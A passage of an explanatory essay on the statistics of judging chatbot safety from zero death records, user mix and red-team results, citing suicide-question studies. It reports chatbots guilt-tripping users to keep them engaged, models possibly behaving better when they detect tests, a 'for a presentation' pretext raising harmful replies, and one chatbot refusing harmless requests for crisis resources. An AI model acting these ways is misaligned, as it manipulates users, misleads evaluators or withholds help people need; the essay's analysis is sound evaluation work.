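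Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have felt without it. Deng and colleagues also left out people with serious mental health conditions, who matter most when comparing deaths.

### What is known about real users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a sample of messages by topic and purpose. The sample contained 1.58 million messages that adults on individual plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. By the end of that period, more than 70% of use was unrelated to work.

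Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations and counts the "affective" ones, in which people turn to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as counselling or company. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a newer sample and counts conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives.

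The table sets these results side by side. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* and from United Nations University.

| Platform and date | Unit | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Messages | Expressing views or feelings, or playing | 11% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
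| Claude, June 2025 | Conversations | Affective | 2.9% |
| Claude, June 2025 | Conversations | Companionship and role-play | under 0.5% |
| Claude, June 2025 | Conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play | under 0.1% |
| Claude, March–April 2026 | Conversations, after filtering for unique users | Personal guidance | about 6% |

The 2.9% for Claude and the 1.9% for ChatGPT are not evidence that people use Claude more for emotional support, because the first is a share of conversations, the second is a share of messages, and the categories differ. Anthropic also removed conversations about writing stories, and kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. Emotional use of Claude also did not double between 2025 and 2026. The 6% includes questions about careers and personal finance, which make up 37% of the guidance conversations and need not involve any distress.

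None of these percentages gives the share of users who are vulnerable, which separates C from D. If 2% of messages are about loneliness, a few people might write about nothing else, or everyone might mention it once in 50 messages. Those two user populations would probably have very different death rates. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate does count users, but it covers only ChatGPT.

#### Age and time spent

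Character.AI's users were younger and spent longer on the site than ChatGPT's. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, reports Similarweb's estimates for US web visitors from August to October 2025. About 52% of Character.AI's visitors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's. Character.AI's visitors came 26 times a month for 18 minutes each time, or 7.8 hours a month, while ChatGPT's came 13 times for about 6 minutes, or 1.3 hours. A user-year on Character.AI therefore contained about six times as many hours as one on ChatGPT.

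The company's chief executive gave a much higher figure, 80 minutes a day or 40 hours a month, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The two figures probably average over different groups of users. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, but only about 6 million used it on a given day. If those 6 million averaged 80 minutes, the average across all monthly users is 24 minutes a day, or 12 hours a month. Use of the mobile app could explain the rest of the gap.

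Teenagers are largely missing from these data. Similarweb doesn't report under-18s separately, and OpenAI leaves them out of its adoption figures. Character.AI was popular with teenagers, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that they could easily sign up with a false age, so even the company's records would have been unreliable.

Anthropic requires Claude's users to confirm that they are 18 or over, and it closes accounts that it finds belong to minors. If the rule works even partly, Claude should have fewer deaths among teenage users than a platform that admits teenagers, whether or not Claude responds better. Nobody outside the company knows how many teenagers get past the rule.

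Surveys of young people seem to contradict the low percentages in the table. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation. Four in five British 18- to 24-year-olds in that survey had used an AI companion, and 17% had felt dependent on one. Drexel University (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of American teenagers regularly use companion chatbots.

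Both sets of numbers can be right, because surveys count people and the companies count messages or conversations. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a year, 20 of them to a chatbot friend, counts as a companion user in a survey, but only 2% of their messages count as companion use. The surveys also cover young people in one country, using any number of platforms, so we can't use them to work out the mix of users on any single chatbot.

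### What a different user mix does to A and B

In the original invented example, suppose that Platform B is mainly a programming tool, that its users are one fifth as likely as Platform A's to have at-risk conversations, and that all the deaths follow such conversations. B's 20 million user-years then offer only as many chances for a death as 4 million of A's 900 million. If both chatbots treated people in danger equally well, the probability that all 20 reports would miss B is

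(900/904)^20 = 0.92.

The upper bound on the rate ratio was 7.3 per user-year, but it is five times as high, or 36, per at-risk user. B could be up to 36 times as dangerous as A for someone in crisis and still plausibly have no reported deaths. B would need about 727 million user-years for its zero reported deaths to be statistically significant. If deaths on B were also half as likely to become public, the bound would double to 73.

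The evidence in B's favor would be stronger if B were a companion app whose users were five times as likely as A's to have at-risk conversations. The bound would fall to 1.5 and the p-value to 12%, which is still above the usual threshold.

### Adjusting for the user mix

The most direct remedy is stratification, comparing each kind of user on one platform with the same kind on the other. For C and D, the figure is 1 on both platforms for ordinary users and 50 on both for vulnerable ones, so the apparent difference disappears. To do this for real platforms, researchers would need data on deaths and exposure for each group on both platforms, using the same definition of vulnerability.

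They would also have to measure vulnerability before people start using the chatbot, as Deng and colleagues did. If a chatbot made some users depressed and researchers measured depression only afterwards, they would put those users in the high-risk group and wrongly attribute some of the harm to the users' prior vulnerability.

Standardisation turns the separate rates into a single number by applying them to the same population. If 5% of that population is vulnerable, the standardised rate for both C and D is

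0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 per 100 million user-years.

If C's developer had halved both rates, C would get 1.7 and D 3.45, so C would correctly rank as safer. The WHO similarly adjusts its global suicide rate for age.

When each platform is better for a different group, the choice of population can decide which has the lower overall rate. Suppose D's rates were 0.5 for ordinary users and 60 for vulnerable ones, while C's stayed at 1 and 50. In a population with 1% vulnerable users, D would have the lower rate, 1.1 against 1.5. With 10%, C would, 5.9 against 6.5. A single ranking would hide that C is the better choice for vulnerable users.

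A variant called indirect standardisation is more practical for a platform with no reported deaths, because it doesn't require any deaths there. Researchers take each user group's death rate from a platform with many deaths, apply those rates to the user mix of the platform with none, and calculate how many deaths to expect. With C's original rates, a platform with 100 million user-years and 1% vulnerable users would have 1.5 expected deaths and a 22% chance of having none. With 10% vulnerable users, it would have 5.9 expected deaths and only a 0.3% chance of having none. The method still requires the platform's user mix, which companies don't publish.

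#### Comparing a platform with itself

Another approach is to compare the same platform before and after a change, which removes differences between users that stay constant over time. This takes a lot of data. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 changes on 19 platforms, such as shutdowns, new filters and age limits, that had disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. They could find a clear date and enough Reddit discussion to analyse for only 19 of the changes.

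They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from communities devoted to the platforms, starting 90 days before each change and ending 14 days after it. Software flagged language that suggested distress. A statistical model estimated the trend before each change and tested for a sudden jump or new trend afterwards. The model also used discussions about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for events that affected everyone.

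Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the changes. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had visibly upset users, so the rise doesn't show that safety measures in general cause distress. The people posting in a community just after an unpopular announcement may also differ from those who posted before it, so even this design doesn't rule out confounding.

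Deaths are much too rare for the same method. The earlier calculation for two equally used platforms applies here, so detecting a halving of A's death rate would take about 3.2 billion user-years, split between the periods before and after the change. While that use accumulated, the mix of users could shift for reasons other than the change. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

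### When design changes who the users are

However, a developer's choices partly determine who uses a product and how, so adjusting for the user mix can hide a real benefit of the design.

Anthropic attributes the very low share of romantic and sexual role-play on Claude to training that discourages it. If such role-play makes some people dangerously attached to a chatbot, refusing it could prevent deaths even if the model is no better at handling a crisis. Age checks could also prevent deaths by keeping out people at greater risk.

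Companies influence heavy use too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI had new characters email users to draw them into more conversations. Harvard professor De Freitas analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The chatbots used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, in 37.4% of their replies. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Comparing only people who use two products for the same number of hours would ignore the possibility that one product had created more heavy users.

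Suppose platform D once had the same user mix as platform C, with 59 deaths in a billion user-years. It then introduced age checks and refused romantic role-play, and 90 million user-years of heavy use by vulnerable people went elsewhere. D's deaths would fall to 14 and its rate to 1.5 per 100 million user-years. D's design changes would have caused this drop, but a stratified comparison would find no improvement because the rate within each group would be the same as before.

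Researchers therefore have to decide which differences in user mix to adjust for. D's safeguards deserve credit for its low number of vulnerable users if those users left because of the safeguards, but not if D has few of them because it advertises to programmers. Researchers can rarely separate such causes cleanly on real platforms. Claude's low share of role-play, for example, could reflect its training, its reputation as a tool for work, or both, and Anthropic had no version of Claude without that training to compare it with.

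### Three meanings of "safer"

Someone who calls a platform safer could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What to compare | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds better | What happens to similar people in similar conversations | Tests with the same prompts, or harm rates within matched groups |
| The product harms fewer of its users | Harm per user, including the effect of design on the user mix | Harms and exposure, adjusted only for differences that design did not cause |
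| Fewer people are harmed overall | Total harm with and without the design | Follow-up of people who leave or never join |

One claim can be true without the other. If C halved its rates, its model would respond better than D's, but C would still have more deaths per user. If D drove away vulnerable users, it would harm fewer of its own users without its model responding any better. Whether fewer people were harmed overall would depend on where those users went.

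Some users restricted by one platform seem to go to less careful competitors. After Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, the Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives and small developers competing to recruit them. One developer, Dennis Colley, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Another, Minh Luong, said his platform OpenCharacter had reached 100,000 users and let people plug in models without safety guardrails. Many of the small platforms check age only with a tickbox.

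Adults may also leave because of safety measures, since age checks can involve a face scan or identity document. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one user who feared hacking and identification and stopped using a platform because it asked for face verification.

This evidence shows that displacement happens, but not how much. OpenCharacter's developer reports 100,000 users, only 0.5% of the 20 million that Character.AI once had each month. But dozens of similar sites exist, and nobody has tracked how many of the people who left Character.AI joined one.

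Whether D's safety measures saved anyone could depend on the missing number. Suppose the alternative sites have 100 deaths per 100 million user-years among vulnerable heavy users, twice the rate D had.

| Share of the 90 million displaced user-years that move to these sites (invented) | Deaths on D | Deaths elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety measures | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| None | 14 | 0 | 14 |
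| A tenth | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Half | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| All | 14 | 90 | 104 |

D's record improves by the same amount no matter how many of its former users move to other sites. Total deaths fall only if the share of users who move, multiplied by the death rate at the new sites, is less than the old rate of 50. If the new sites are twice as dangerous, fewer than half of the users can move if the total is to fall. Deaths on small, obscure sites may also be less likely to become public, so the reported total could fall even while the true total rose.

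The table counts only deaths linked to a chatbot, so it leaves out any risk from giving up chatbots altogether. Some people who do so may turn to friends or a doctor and do better, but others may lose the only support they had. Do and colleagues found a rise in suicidal expression, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Companies can't settle this with their own conversation data. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for personal guidance mentioned other sources of support, but acknowledges that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if Claude had been unavailable.

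## How far a clean record should change belief

Platform B's clean record is some evidence of safety, but chance, missed reports and differences between users all weaken that evidence. Its strength depends on how many reports we would have expected if B were dangerous.

People read both too much and too little into clean records. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure in them. The opposite mistake is to dismiss every clean record with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

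### Where the slogan goes wrong

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an argument among geologists in the 1890s about how foreign boulders had reached parts of England. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors. He asked why, if a glacier had carried the boulders, it hadn't left the usual ridge of debris. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

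Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces in many places and geologists had found very few. His argument was sound if the traces were that likely to form and survive. The philosopher Elliott Sober later explained in terms of probability that failing to find evidence always counts at least slightly against a hypothesis that made finding it more likely, but the effect can be so small that ignoring it seems harmless.

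In medicine, the slogan is a warning about small trials. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a comparison of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The p-value of 0.64 for A and B warrants the same caution.

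Weak evidence can still add up. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five showed a significant effect on their own, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

### The likelihood ratio of a zero

If μ is the expected number of reports, the Poisson probability of having none is e^(−μ). To compare two hypotheses that predict μ₁ and μ₂ reports, we divide one probability by the other:

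e^(−μ₁) ÷ e^(−μ₂) = e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For a count of zero, it depends only on the difference between the expected number of reports under each hypothesis. We multiply our prior odds on the two hypotheses by this ratio to get the odds we should give them now.

In the invented example, we would expect 0.44 reports if B were as dangerous as A, and none if B never harmed anyone. Zero reports is therefore e^0.44, or 1.56, times as likely if B never harms anyone as it is if B is as dangerous as A. If B were half as dangerous as A, we would expect 0.22 reports, and zero reports would be only 1.25 times as likely as it would be if B were as dangerous as A. Someone who initially thought B was equally likely to be half as dangerous as A or just as dangerous would move from 50% to about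 56% confidence that B is the safer platform.

The absence of reports for B is better evidence against very high rates. If B were five times as dangerous as A, we would expect 2.2 reports. Zero reports would be about six times as likely if B were only as dangerous as A.

When every hypothesis predicts almost no events, observing none gives almost no reason to favour one over another. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how such a result was nearly misread in a study of how AI models behave when a tool occasionally fails. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. These empty results looked like the sharp change in behaviour that the researchers had predicted at low rates. But each set had at most 50 trials, so at least 95% of the sets would be expected to contain no failures whatever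 the models did.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

Now suppose that B has accumulated 500 million user-years and still has no reported deaths. Suppose also that its users are similar to A's and that deaths among them are as likely to become public. If B were as dangerous as A, we would expect 11.1 reports.

| B's clean record favours (invented example) | 20 million user-years | 500 million user-years |
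|---|---|---|
| "Never harms anyone" over "as dangerous as A" | 1.56 | 67,000 |
| "Half as dangerous as A" over "as dangerous as A" | 1.25 | 260 |

Even someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against B being half as dangerous should now favour that hypothesis by 26 to 1. The longer record is equivalent to 25 records of B's current length, so the factor for "never harms anyone" is the unrounded value of 1.56 raised to the 25th power.

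These large factors depend on the assumptions about users and reporting, and on the assumption that the deaths are independent. The next table keeps the 500 million user-years but changes one or two assumptions at a time. Where the users differ, "as dangerous" means as dangerous to a person at risk.

| What changes (invented example) | Factor for "never harms anyone" | Factor for "half as dangerous" |
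|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67,000 | 260 |
| B's deaths are half as likely to become public | 260 | 16 |
| B's users are a fifth as likely to have at-risk conversations | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Both of these | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Deaths cluster strongly (φ = 1 in the negative binomial formula) | 12 | 1.8 |

A factor of 67,000 can therefore shrink to 3 even if no one discovers a death. It makes sense to ask how sure we are of the assumptions behind a very large factor before relying on it.

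More use can't show whether B's harms stay hidden, but a steady flow of reports about non-fatal incidents on B would suggest that people notice its failures and make them public. Brewer describes a similar argument by the geologist Robert Stern, who thinks a gap in the evidence for moving continental plates is real because evidence survives from both before and after it.

Brewer also argues that geologists should take missing traces seriously even when they had little chance of finding any, because doing so leads them to test their assumptions about how traces form and survive. That is a good reason to investigate how deaths on B would come to light, but it does not make B's short record stronger evidence.

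### Starting from a prior belief

A likelihood ratio compares two rates at a time. To get an expected rate for B, we also need a prior distribution over all possible rates.

The gamma distribution is convenient for this. It has two parameters, a shape and an exposure, and works as if we had already seen that many reports in that much use. A shape of 1 and an exposure of 45 million user-years give an expected rate of 2.2 per 100 million, the same as A's. The updating rule in *Bayesian Analysis of Poisson Count Data* adds the new reports to the shape and the new use to the exposure:

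(1 + 0) ÷ (45 million + 20 million) = 1.5 reported deaths per 100 million user-years.

B's record lowers the expected rate by about 30%. The probability that B's rate is below A's observed rate rises from 63% to 76%. It starts above 50% because this prior makes low rates likely and balances them with a small chance of very high ones. With 500 million user-years, the expected rate would fall to 0.18.

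But the result depends on how firmly we held the prior belief. All three priors below have an expected rate of 2.2.

| Prior (shape and exposure) | Expected rate after 20 million user-years | After 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 reports in 4.5 million user-years | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 1 report in 45 million | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 reports in 225 million | 2.0 | 0.69 |

#### Priors that are supposed to contain no information

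When the count is zero, analysts cannot avoid this choice by using a "noninformative" prior, though they often try. Such a prior is meant to let the data determine the conclusion, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the standard noninformative priors give different results in this case. For B, a prior that makes all rates equally plausible gives an expected rate of 5 per 100 million. Another common one, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.5.

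The main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. The equivalent bound from a noninformative prior ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior chosen. Some of these priors are also absurd. For example, treating every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely implies a 50% chance that most patients will have a serious reaction.

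Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what doctors already know. They start with an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Accounting for the 167 patients lowers the expected risk to 0.022%.

This is a surprisingly large fall, since the old risk implies only 0.25 expected reactions among 167 patients. Most of the fall comes from the shape of the prior. The distribution Winkler and colleagues fitted gives the new agent about a two-thirds chance of harming fewer than one patient in a million, which few radiologists would believe of an untested product. A second distribution from the same family fits the same two judgements and gives an expected risk of about 0.07%, three times as high. Winkler and colleagues are right that we should use prior knowledge, but two numbers are not enough to describe it. It would help to ask the radiologists whether they accept what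 the fitted distribution implies.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does not need a complete prior, and applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

Suppose that B's tests before release left an assessor 80% confident that its rate is at most half of A's. In the least favourable case, B's rate is either exactly half of A's or just above A's. B's 20 million user-years with no reported deaths would then raise the assessor's confidence that B is no more dangerous than A from 80% to only 83%, while 500 million would raise it to 99.9%. With the shorter record, most of the assessor's confidence comes from the tests, so someone would need to check that the tests justify it.

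### Why comparing upper bounds misleads

Quigley and colleagues argue that decision-makers should not compare interventions by their upper bounds. A new product has a high bound simply because few people have used it. A platform with no reported deaths in its first million user-years would have a bound of 300 per 100 million user-years. In the invented example, A's upper bound is 3.2 and B's is 15, but that doesn't make A the safer choice.

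They also warn that pessimism builds up when people combine bounds. If B has no reports of any of five kinds of harm, each kind has a bound of 15, and adding them gives 75. But the bound on all five together is still 15, because the combined number of reports is also zero.

The 2/(5n) formula comes from Quigley and Revie's *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (2011) and minimizes the largest expected error. In one example, a hospital changed its sepsis treatment and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1%. For these 50 patients, the rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, while the 2/(5n) formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which is interpreted as a sign of improvement.

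This reading is too generous, because at the national rate we would expect only half a death among 50 patients. The formula's result also depends entirely on the number of patients. With 39 patients and no deaths, the same hospital would appear slightly worse than the national average. Likewise, Platform B would appear more dangerous than A before it reached 18 million user-years and safer afterward, even though nothing had happened.

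A high bound is not always cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. She was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results.

A father whose daughter had tested positive for an illness needed the test's false-positive rate to work out the chance that she was ill. If the rate were the observed zero, she would certainly be ill. If it were the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance would be less than 2%, because a higher false-positive rate makes a false alarm more likely. The bound is supposed to be cautious, but here it would make a sick child look healthier. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert opinion and used an expected rate of 1 in 14,000, which gave a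 5.3% chance of illness.

The same could happen with chatbots. If B's developer compared a new version with the old one's upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million user-years, a rate of 10 would look like an improvement.

### Clean results in safety tests

Companies also cite clean records from red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change belief. Kaur compares a harm rate p with a lower rate rp, usually with r = 0.5. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the likelihood ratio is

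((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))^n, or about e^(−np(1 − r)) when p is small.

The exponent is again the difference in expected harms. The table shows Kaur's results for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, as factors that favour one rate over the other.

| Higher rate p, compared with half of it | No harmful replies | One harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
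| 0.5% | 3.7 for the lower | 1.8 for the lower |
| 0.1% | 1.3 for the lower | 1.5 for the higher |
| 0.01% | 1.03 for the lower | 1.95 for the higher |

A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when the rate p is below ln(1/r) ÷ (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% for AdvBench. The two are equally strong at that rate. Above it, the clean record is stronger, which Kaur presents as an answer to critics who call safety benchmarks almost worthless.

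The answer is right, but the comparison with a failure is easy to misread. If the rate p is 1%, we would expect about five failures, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. As Kaur acknowledges, one failure counts against the model only if p is below about 0.27%. A clean record therefore outweighs contrary evidence only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

At Platform B's 20 million user-years, one reported death would be stronger evidence than none. Its record of zero deaths favours "half as dangerous as A" over "as dangerous as A" by a factor of 1.25, whereas a single death would favour "as dangerous as A" over "half as dangerous" by a factor of 1.6.

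#### How many prompts a claim needs

Kaur's sample-size table gives the number of prompts, all without a harmful reply, that different claims require.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
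| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. They can support substantial claims about harms that occur in 1% of replies, but only weak claims about harms that occur in 0.1%. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, testing can't support any claim in the last column. Comparing two models is harder than assessing one, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

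The shift in belief needed to justify release depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the prior odds of the model being unsafe are O. Kaur shows that a clean result justifies release if it lowers those odds by at least a factor of L × O. With L = 100 and even prior odds, that factor is 100.

By the same standard, choosing B on the grounds that it is half as dangerous as A, rather than equally dangerous, would require about 414 million user-years without a reported death. Good evidence from other sources can replace much of that record. If such evidence had already reduced the odds that B is as dangerous as A to 1:9, the record would need to shift the odds by a factor of only 11, which would take about 217 million user-years.

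#### From test prompts to real use

The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximate correction reduces AdvBench's 520 prompts to the equivalent of 153. At a rate of 1%, the factor for a clean result then falls from 13.7 to about 2.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Kaur gives an illustrative campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9, as much as from 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know how often their methods work on each kind of model, and companies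 almost never publish this. A campaign with a hundred follow-up questions still counts as a single trial, because each question depends on the answers before it.

The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, because few companies publish usable figures. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, which would make a clean record weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Even a perfect score puts no upper limit on the harm rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble what users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages were a sample of ordinary use, so this result doesn't show that the benchmarks are poor tests of deliberate attacks. The sample also included only the opening messages of conversations,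 so the comparison leaves out long exchanges, where OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken.

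## Measuring failures that happen more often than deaths

Unsafe replies are much more common than deaths, so researchers need far less data to compare how often chatbots produce them. Similarly, differences between cars show up in injury crashes long before they show up in fatal ones. Researchers can send the same prompts to several models, or sample real conversations and check how the chatbot responded.

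Suppose that, in the invented example, Platform A's chatbot responds badly in 10% of at-risk conversations and Platform B's in 5%. With about 340 at-risk conversations from each platform, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If B's death rate were also half of A's, detecting that difference would take 42 billion user-years.

### RAND's 30 questions

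In October 2024, a team from the research institute RAND and two partner institutions put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was. The team asked each model every question 100 times and sorted the 9,000 replies into direct and indirect answers, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

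None of the chatbots directly answered any question about suicide in the riskiest category. In the next category down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, some of them about how lethal particular methods are. It answered low-risk questions slightly less often, 73% of the time, and tended to avoid requests for help, such as for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*.

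These odds do not rank the chatbots by safety, because a direct answer can be the right one. Gemini avoided harmless questions as well as dangerous ones.

The models in that test are now old. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six newer general-purpose models and Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

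| Model | Very high risk | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 33.6% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.7% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 56.2% | 66.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 15.6% | 54.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 64.6% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| Ash | 0.2% | 0% | 18.3% | 26.6% | 5.3% |

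Ash, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never directly answered a high-risk question, but Ash was also the most reluctant to answer harmless ones. When asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, while every other model did so at least 74% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's indirectness could reflect sensitivity to risk or indiscriminate avoidance.

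Asking the same question 100 times also provides less evidence than 100 different questions would. GPT-5.1's 13.7% in the riskiest category comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered directly 81 times. For the five high-risk questions, the paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between GPT-5.1 and Ash, treating every reply as independent. If we count each question only once, GPT-5.1 was more direct on all five, and the two-sided p-value is

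2 × (1/2)^5 = 6%.

The smaller p-value is good evidence that the models differ on these five questions, but the 6% figure is a better guide to whether they would differ on similar questions.

### Harmful replies from Ash and six general models

Stamatis and colleagues ran three more published tests. One uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. The researchers sent each prompt 100 times and then added a simple pretext, "This is for a presentation." A language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

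| Model | Suicide and self-harm | All topics | Suicide and self-harm, with pretext | All topics, with pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 17.2% | 29.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 22.7% | 10.5% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 25.1% | 58.1% | 75.7% |
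| Ash | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |

Ash had the lowest overall rate of harmful replies, both with and without the pretext. But the pretext raised its rate on suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10.0%, which is not significantly different from Gemini 3 Flash's 10.5%. On substance-use prompts without the pretext, DeepSeek V3 had a lower rate than Ash, at 4.1% compared with 9.9%.

Every model scored close to 100% on the two remaining tests, so these tests could not distinguish between the models. One contains plainly dangerous requests, and the other uses several messages to try to talk a model out of refusing.

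The researchers tested all the models, including Ash, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and without the finished product's safeguards. The results compare the underlying models, but a person in crisis uses a product such as the ChatGPT app, which may add its own safeguards. The study does not show whether Ash would still lead if every product had its safeguards on.

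Slingshot AI also has an interest in the result. Four of the six authors work for the company, and it has helped fund the research of a fifth, at New York University. Publishing detailed results, including some unfavourable to Ash, makes the study easier to check, but a replication by people with no connection to the company would be more convincing.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also audited conversations between Ash and its users, this time with the product's safeguards on. Ash's model is trained to recognise suicide and self-injury risk and to give users crisis contacts. A separate classifier monitors what users write and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The researchers counted a failure when a user at risk received crisis resources from neither the model nor the banner.

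The sample consisted of 10,000 randomly selected conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model assessed each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the model flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
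| Assessments, out of four, that had to find a risk | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk in | 45 | 35 |
| Ash's model gave crisis resources in | 42 | 35 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 |

The researchers made the flagging rule stricter in December because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two positive assessments had contained a failure.

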